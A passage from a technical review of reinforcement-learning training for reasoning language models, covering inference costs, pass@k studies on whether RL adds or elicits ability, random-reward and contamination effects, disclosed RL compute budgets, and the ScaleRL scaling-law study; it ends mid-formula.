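Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but argues that the cost of reaching any given score falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reaching roughly 27% took OpenAI's o4-mini about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

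Epoch AI attributes the fall partly to smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, and partly to more concise reasoning. It notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much more concise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 also did better with thinking off, scoring 50.0% on AIME 2024 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 20 points more than 3.7 in the same mode. Later models can therefore score higher with the same number of tokens than Ord's line for 3.7 suggests, although their pretraining may also have improved. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained on a larger model's output do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may be too steep.

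Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. It points out that newer models also use more tokens because they complete bigger tasks, which would take people longer too. It would count a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost had risen relative to the cost of paying a person for the same work. It suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from such a rise, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

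This objection does little to weaken Ord's reading of the AIME gains. The questions stayed the same size while the number of tokens per question rose, so the models' cost did increase relative to a person's, but it was still low. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a full budget of 64,000 thinking tokens on a question, the thinking would cost 96 cents. Students taking the exam have an average of 12 minutes per question.

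## Small open base models: does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

Comparing a model before and after reasoning training rules out new pretraining as the cause of a gain, but it doesn't show how much of the skill the base model already had. Reinforcement learning might teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might make the model reliably solve problems it previously solved only occasionally. Small models with public weights are the best ones for studying this question because outsiders can train them and sample thousands of answers before and after training.

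### DeepSeek-AI's trials on smaller models

DeepSeek-AI tried R1-Zero's method on two of Alibaba's base models and published the results in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It chose the first, Qwen2-Math-7B, for its age. Alibaba released this 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so its pretraining text should contain no solutions written by a reasoning model. DeepSeek-AI trained it for about 10,000 updates and compared it with Alibaba's own post-trained version:

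| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct (ordinary post-training) | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The gain is about 14 points, or four questions, in each year. If the two models had been tested on separate exams, the average gain over the 60 questions would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Leaked questions can't explain the 2025 result either, since the base model is older than the exam.

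The second model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps, about the same as Alibaba's early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview (50.0%). R1-Zero reached 77.9% by the same method from a much larger base. (Fine-tuning the 32B model on R1's written solutions, a different method, worked better than reinforcement learning.)

DeepSeek-AI first tried reinforcement learning, without success, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It concludes that the method needs a sufficiently large base model. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which is no larger than the models that failed, did improve. Its specialised mathematical pretraining is a plausible reason, but outsiders can't compare it with the failed 7B model because DeepSeek-AI does not name that model.

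### The pass@k experiments

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether training makes new problems solvable. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and compared the share of problems each solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k). If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get.

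The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions came from public projects, most of which had used GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, to AIME 2024. The base and trained models in each pair received the same prompt and could write up to 16,384 tokens. On the AIME, each model made 1,024 attempts per question.

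The trained models scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. Even the trained models with the strongest AIME scores, which led by nearly 30 points at one attempt, fell behind as attempts increased. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

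Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and held back another 821 for testing. The scores on the held-back problems moved in opposite directions:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

An example with two problems shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

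$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, yet it solves only one of the two problems. GRPO makes this trade-off likely. With 16 rollouts per question, 97% of groups for problem A contain a correct solution that the model can learn from, but only 28% of groups for B do. Most updates therefore favour whatever works on A, and if B needs a different approach, the model may stop using it.

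Yue and colleagues checked whether the trained model's solutions were new by measuring how well the base model could predict them, token by token. The solutions were much like the ones the base model was already most likely to write. This supports the view that training brings out existing reasoning, but the test covered only two AIME questions.

The experiments were also much smaller than DeepSeek-AI's. The 450-step run generated about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and the largest models had 32 billion parameters. The experiments show what short training does to small models, and R1-Zero's longer training of a larger model may have done more.

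### Lucky answers on the AIME

Pass@k at large k is a poor measure on the AIME, because there are only 1,000 possible answers. A program that guessed at random, 1,024 times per question, would hit the right answer at least once with probability

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1024} \approx 64\%$$

Uniform random guessing would "solve" about 19 of the 30 questions. Models do not guess uniformly, but a base model whose wrong answers are widely scattered will hit the right answer by luck more often than a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong one. Guessing therefore favours the base model in the range where it overtakes the trained model.

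Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses in two ways. They first removed the AIME questions that Qwen2.5-7B sometimes got right when it answered without any working. On the remaining 18, the curves behaved much as before. They then read the solutions to the questions that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of six such questions, excluding a seventh that they could not classify, and the trained model had at least one to four of six. So not all the base model's rare successes were guesses, but there were too few questions to show which model can solve more.

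Even careful readers can mistake a lucky answer for correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues print two solutions as examples of correct base-model reasoning, but one contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The question asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are too low by 100, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and its final answer of 73 is right.

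In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that such cases explain the crossover. They proposed a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with an open reinforcement-learning recipe. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to judge each solution several times.

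Ordinary pass@k showed the same crossover that Yue and colleagues found. On the stricter score, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024, especially on the 2025 exam, which came out after Qwen2.5's training. The difference was less apparent on easier sets such as MATH-500, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model did not improve.

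Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and 30% of a model's rollouts are sound. The average reward is 0.34 and its standard deviation is 0.47. In GRPO, a sound rollout has an expected advantage of (0.90 − 0.34)/0.47, or about +1.2, and a flawed one has about −0.5. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, though it still rewards flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer.

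The judge is the weak point. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and report similar results whether they required one approval or unanimous approval. But they count reasoning as correct only if it is both accurate and complete, and a base model often skips steps. The judge may have rejected some of the base model's solutions that were right but badly written, in which case part of the trained model's lead comes from better presentation.

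Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, because a program must produce the right output on many inputs. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a paper on a small Nvidia reasoning model, the lead from reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at 8 attempts to 1.2 at 128. The paper attributes this to the exam's limited range of answers. On a recent set of programming problems, the lead was still 5 points at 128 attempts. However, Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones on programming too, so lucky guesses can't fully explain why base models catch up.

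### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that the training runs were too short, though the evidence for this in mathematics is modest. *BroRL* (2025) starts from a model that had reached a plateau after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Continuing with 16 rollouts per question raised its average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.02. With 512 rollouts, which give rare solutions more chance to appear, the score reached 62.85. These gains in average score don't show whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

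Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse more to the choice of problems than to the length of training. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

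They therefore concentrated training on problems with few or no correct rollouts. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout is wrong, so they used a reward of −1 for wrong answers, which discourages the failed attempts even when there is no success to copy. The results on AIME 2025, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 53.3% |
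| GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Modified training | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Chen and colleagues take the higher pass@256 as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. The gain over the base model is three questions, and guessing might explain some of it, because a model that learns to avoid its usual wrong answers will try a wider range of numbers. On the two other hard test sets, the model trained with the modified method only matched the base model at 256 attempts.

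They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the total still fell because the model could no longer solve a larger number that it had been able to solve before. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found the same imbalance across a range of models and tests, with more questions losing a verified solution than gaining one.

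Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked at individual questions. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems, and sampled 1,024 answers per question before and after. Qwen went from 27 to 25 solved questions on AIME 2024, but from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. Gemma went from 20 to 18 on AIME 2025. Only four questions account for Qwen's changes:

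| Question | Correct answers before, of 1,024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Placing coloured chips on a grid (2024) | 3 | 0 |
| Colouring an octagon (2024) | 1 | 0 |
| Area of a region (2025) | 0 | 24 |
| Remainder from a recurrence (2025) | 0 | 1 |

Blind guessing would produce about one correct answer in 1,024 attempts on average, so three of the four changes could easily be luck. Cheng and colleagues find neither year's change statistically significant. Only the area question gives reasonable evidence of a real change, and it favours the trained model.

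The study's clearest case of an added ability comes from a planning test in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets. Gemma failed one puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before training, but succeeded in 749 after training on mathematics alone. A guess is very unlikely to produce a complete valid plan, and if Gemma had started with even a 0.3% chance of solving the puzzle on each attempt, it would probably have succeeded at least once before training. Yet its average score on the whole test fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, because it did worse on puzzles it could already solve.

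Cheng and colleagues also had a language model classify the approach in each of 16 solutions per question, on 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Training reduced the average number of different approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Some of these approaches may not be new, since one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

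Adding ability and bringing it out may not be entirely separate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 90%, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts, so a problem that was out of reach in practice becomes solvable without the model learning any new kind of step.

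### Experiments that control the pretraining

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen learned in pretraining, which makes it hard to say what reinforcement learning added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by pretraining their own models on synthetic arithmetic word problems. (This Yue is not the Yue who led the pass@k study.) The models had only 100 million parameters, and every problem had a known number of operations. A program checked the steps as well as the answer, which largely prevents lucky guesses from counting as correct.

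In one study, researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. On tests with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, improved pass@128 on the longer problems by up to 42%. Training on problems that were far too hard, with 17 to 20 operations, did not have the same effect. Reinforcement learning therefore added ability only when the training problems were just beyond what the model could already solve reliably.

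A second experiment changed the setting of the stories. When pretraining contained none or only 0.1% of the simplest problems in a new setting, the model's skills did not carry over to that setting after reinforcement learning. With 1%, they did, even for problems with 20 operations.

Mid-training on selected text can supply such material. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

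Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, reached a similar result with ordinary text and larger models. They trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch. In one series, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of general web text, then trained it on up to 42 billion tokens of mathematical text before post-training. Without the mathematical text, reinforcement learning sometimes left the model worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning helped more as they added more mathematical text.

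Their models also showed the familiar narrowing after four passes through the reinforcement-learning problems, with pass@16 falling sharply while the share of correct answers on solvable problems kept rising.

These models are far weaker than models that do well on the AIME, so the 1% threshold may not apply to V3-Base. But unlike the comparisons of finished models, the experiments deliberately changed the pretraining text and measured the effect. They give good evidence that the same reinforcement learning can add a lot, a little or nothing, depending on the base model.

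### Random rewards and leaked questions

Some base models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the best-known case. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for or worsened Llama and OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

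A random reward carries no information about which rollouts are right, so it can't teach mathematics. Any lasting improvement has to come from something the model could already do. The review lists three competing explanations:

- GRPO's clipping limits some updates more than others, which can strengthen a model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing code, a habit that helps on MATH-500.
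- Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random updates might make memorised solutions easier to recall.
- Stronger models benefit more. On this account, clipping has too small an effect to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests the second explanation with newly generated calculation problems, which Qwen could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. With correct rewards, the model could even exceed its best result from 16 attempts before training. Leaked questions therefore probably account for much of the surprising gain on MATH-500.

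*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the mathematics problem. Although the strings contained no problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. The model had evidently learned the mathematics in pretraining but did not use it reliably until training made it respond as if solving a problem. The paper reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Other results conflict with this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not help consistently and sometimes did harm.

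*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from short training to producing answers in the expected format, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking. The paper also examines 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29 at least once.

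Random rewards and leaked questions do not explain the large AIME gains. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the random-reward gains largely vanish on AIME 2025, while Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, R1 and DAPO-Qwen-32B all did well on that exam compared with the models they started from or their ordinary versions. A 20-point gain on MATH-500 can come from format, habit or memory, but answering a new AIME question correctly usually takes a sound solution.

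### How far "no new pretraining" is a fair description

The phrase accurately describes what changed between V3-Base and R1-Zero, and in the small models that researchers trained by reinforcement learning. It is misleading if it suggests that pretraining contributed little to the reasoning.

DeepSeek-AI says it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding model-written text. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the company acknowledges that V3-Base had therefore been trained on a significant amount of written reasoning. This training let the model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

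However, V3-Base had not simply learned to copy o1. Its pretraining text ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so the OpenAI answers in it almost certainly came from ordinary chat models. Qwen2-Math-7B is also older than o1 and still improved. Reinforcement learning can produce long reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model if the base model has seen enough ordinary mathematics.

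If a developer adds mathematical text late in pretraining to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, a practice called mid-training, a fixed-base comparison includes that training in the base model, even though part of the gain depends on it. The compute for the reinforcement-learning stage then understates how much the developer used to improve reasoning. This applies to any model whose developer keeps its pretraining secret, including o1 and the Qwen models.

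Whether the ability was new matters less for the exam score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could correctly answer 16 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions within 256 attempts at each, but it averaged about two correct answers with one attempt per question.

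## Larger reinforcement-learning runs and the gains they bought

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 4% as many GPU-hours as its base model's pretraining. Six months after R1's release, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart on which the two stages looked about the same size. Other developers have disclosed ratios between these two, and some have disclosed ratios far below 4%. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute only slightly if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining, but more than fivefold if it starts at 100%.

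### What developers have disclosed since R1

Reinforcement learning used the least compute relative to pretraining in models that first learned from other reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated the share for one of these, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, from its published settings. The run had 90 steps of 64 problems, with 8 rollouts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts. Epoch AI assumed an average rollout length of 10,000 tokens, the visual midpoint of a chart in Microsoft's report. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run needed about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter model, under 0.01% of its pretraining compute.

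Nvidia reported using 140,000 H100 GPU-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization, which gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 0.4% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used for the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B. R1-Zero's processors reached only 4.4% utilization, and at that rate the share would be closer to 0.06%. Nvidia's GPU-hours were 0.45% of Meta's 30.8 million, a comparison that doesn't depend on assumed utilization.

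Llama-Nemotron Ultra's scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1, but Nvidia had already fine-tuned it on R1's solutions. Much of the performance of SU-01, a small model with about 3 billion active parameters, also came from fine-tuning. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes training it on 338,000 worked solutions and then on about 205,000 rollouts, 4% as many as R1-Zero generated.

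xAI went to the other extreme in July 2025. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the company's statement that Grok 4 had ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. Ord reproduces the chart from the launch video, on which reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* likewise describes training "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 processors.

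If the bars on that chart measure GPU time, and Grok 4's processors lost as much efficiency in reinforcement learning as R1-Zero's did, equal bars would mean that reinforcement learning used only about an eighth as much arithmetic as pretraining.

Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, based on what it knows of Grok 3 and assumptions about how much more compute Grok 4 used. If half of that went to reinforcement learning, that stage cost about $245 million and took about 1,200 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's. Six months earlier, Amodei had written that companies were working to raise spending to this level.

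DeepSeek-AI increased its share more slowly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports a reinforcement-learning budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, about twice the share for R1 and R1-Zero together. It gives no breakdown, and elsewhere it applies the 10% to post-training as a whole. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the specialist models. DeepSeek-AI trained these by large-scale reinforcement learning in six fields, including mathematics and programming, and used their solutions to train the final model.

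The electronics company Xiaomi published its spending in dollars. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. Xiaomi does not give the cost of pretraining, but the published sizes allow an estimate:

| | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Pretraining cost at V3's price per FLOP | Reinforcement learning as a share |
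|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 42 billion | 30 trillion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | $12 million | about 21% |
| Flash | 15 billion | 48 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | $7 million | about 13% |

Xiaomi may have used different processors and prices from DeepSeek-AI, so either share could be wrong by a factor of two.

The share of tokens was much smaller. Each step used about 25,000 rollouts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and Xiaomi's timeline of the runs covers 30 steps. If those steps were Pro's whole run, it processed about 96 billion tokens, 0.3% as many as in pretraining. The rollouts are mostly long sessions in which the model writes and tests software, so each token costs more than in pretraining. Another 13% of Pro's spending went on grading, partly by a model that inspected and compared the solutions.

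The most direct measurement comes from a smaller project. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which is 2.2% of the about 35,000 it lists for continued pretraining. The percentage would be even lower if it included the original pretraining of the model the project started from.

| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Unit | Evidence |
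|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | FLOP | estimate, with the length read off a chart |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 0.45% | GPU-hours | measured |
| Indic-first model | 2.2% of continued pretraining | GPU-hours | measured |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | cost | company statement |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | about 13% | cost | reported spending, estimated pretraining |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | about 21% | cost | reported spending, estimated pretraining |
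| Grok 4 | about 100% | unclear | read off a company chart |

Most of these figures leave out the trial runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model, explains that post-training takes repeated runs because researchers have less theory to guide their choice of settings. For supervised fine-tuning alone, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours.

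### What the larger budgets bought

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.1% on AIME 2025 at pass@1. R1 had scored 75% on one of that year's two exams. The larger reinforcement-learning budget may not explain all of the 18-point difference, because DeepSeek-AI also changed the attention mechanism and pretrained the model further on more than 900 billion tokens.

The V3.2-Speciale variant is a closer comparison. DeepSeek-AI trained it only on reasoning data and relaxed the penalty for long answers. The company describes it as high-compute but does not say how much more compute it used.

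| Test | V3.2 | Tokens per answer | Speciale | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% | 16,000 | 96.0% | 23,000 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (university-run school contest) | 92.5% | 19,000 | 99.2% | 27,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad questions with short answers) | 78.3% | 27,000 | 84.5% | 45,000 |

On the AIME, Speciale gained less than one question while writing 44% more tokens. GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking all scored between 94% and 95% in the same comparison, so scores are too close to the maximum to measure the gains from a larger run. The models' scores still differ on harder tests, though Speciale's lead on them also comes with longer answers.

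Xiaomi directed large reinforcement-learning runs at software instead. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, reinforcement learning raised Pro from 58.4% to 72.6% and Flash from 48.7% to 65.7%. R1 had gained only seven points over V3 on software repair, and DeepSeek-AI had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Flash, the smaller model, gained more points than Pro for about a third of the money, but it started lower and still finished behind.

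### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

OpenAI increased its reasoning training compute tenfold between o1 and o3. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if developers repeated that increase every three to five months, reasoning training would probably catch up with the largest total training compute budgets by 2026. It could then grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow.

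Epoch AI's illustration started from an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, while the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. At the assumed pace, closing that gap takes 2.2 tenfold steps, or 7 to 11 months. R1-Zero's published settings imply only about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which raises the total to 3.8 steps, or 11 to 19 months. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, this large correction delays the date when reasoning training catches up by only five to eight months, from late 2025 to between December 2025 and August 2026.

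xAI reached the limit within two months of the forecast, if its chart is right. DeepSeek-AI did not keep up the assumed pace. Its share roughly doubled in the 11 months between R1 and V3.2, whereas a tenfold step every five months would have multiplied its compute by about 150. Xiaomi was still at roughly a fifth or less in October 2026. Ord judged in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal spending but were probably close, although he notes that the companies share little about their absolute figures.

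The forecast was therefore about right for the most aggressive spender and too fast for the developers that publish their methods. Epoch AI had said that growth might stall if developers ran short of hard problems with checkable answers, or found that experiments cost far more than the final runs.

### The ScaleRL study

Epoch AI knew of no rigorous study of scaling laws for reasoning training when it made the forecast. Khatri and colleagues carried one out later that year, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 processors. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters:

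1. They fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The standard batch had 48 problems with 16 rollouts each.
2. They kept 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve.
3. They fitted a formula to roughly the first half of a run and checked its prediction against the second half.

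Khatri and colleagues compared training methods in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested each component by removing it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They then trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest of the run. That run generated about 15 million rollouts, nearly three times as many as R1-Zero's training did, but with a much smaller model.

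The formula gives the pass rate R after an amount of compute C:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

The standard ScaleRL run, with 768 rollouts per batch, had a ceiling of 61.0%, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and an exponent B of 1.92. Suppose the model started at 25%. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the ratio C_mid/C is 0.254, and raising it to the power 1.92 gives 0.072. The model has made 1/1.072, or 93%, of its possible 36-point gain, reaching 58.6%.

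With 2,048 rollouts per batch, the ceiling rose to 64.5%, but the midpoint moved out to 10,909 hours and B fell to 1.70. The two formulas, with the same assumed start, give:

| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts per batch | 2,048 rollouts per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 43% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 43% |
| 25,000 | 61% | 57% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A developer who stopped at 10,000 hours would choose the smaller batch, which has the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend choosing methods first by ceiling and then by speed.

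Several changes besides batch size raised the ceiling. Allowing rollouts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61.0% to 64.5%. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other changes, such as averaging the training signal across rollouts differently, mostly affected how quickly the model improved. Three repeats of the same run suggested a margin of error of about 2 points on the ceiling.

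The forecast also depends on the formula. Pretraining studies usually fit a power law, in which the distance from the ceiling shrinks by the same factor each time compute doubles. A power law fitted to the long run from 1,500 to 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, but starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 74%. The S-shaped formula predicted 64.5% from both starting points, close to where the run levelled off.

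These curves predict scores on problems like those used in training, which is easier than predicting exam scores. AIME 2024 scores also rose steadily with compute in the largest runs. With small batches, however, scores on outside tests stalled early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept improving, so a good fit on the held-out problems does not guarantee further gains on the AIME.

### Straight lines and S-curves

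OpenAI's plots for o1 roughly follow a log-linear law, a straight line that gains b points for each tenfold increase in compute. That law and the S-curve are compatible over a short range, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. The slope there is

$$b \approx 0.576\,(A - R_0)\,B$$

In the standard ScaleRL example, the S-curve's slope at its midpoint is 40 points per tenfold increase in compute. A straight line with that slope would predict another 40 points from the next tenfold increase, but the S-curve predicts 18, and less than half a point from the tenfold increase after that.

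Cheng and colleagues tested both laws in October 2026. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted the laws to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both levelled off on several tests, including the AIME, and followed the S-curve. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

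The same researchers offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning raises the probability that the language model picks a strategy that works, and the score follows that probability. Both laws approximate the score's path over a limited range, with an error that grows as the square of the range. For a change of up to 30 percentage points, the calculated error stays below 1%. The derivation assumes a single training problem, so it explains why simple curves can fit but doesn't show that a real run must follow them.

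The curve from a short run can therefore look straight and give almost no information about its ceiling. While a run is still climbing steadily, a straight line is a reasonable way to predict the result of the next doubling. Estimating the ceiling requires data from after the curve has begun to bend.

Neither law explains why some base models gain more than others from the same reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning to puzzles with known solutions. Their law, fitted to 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, is

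$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

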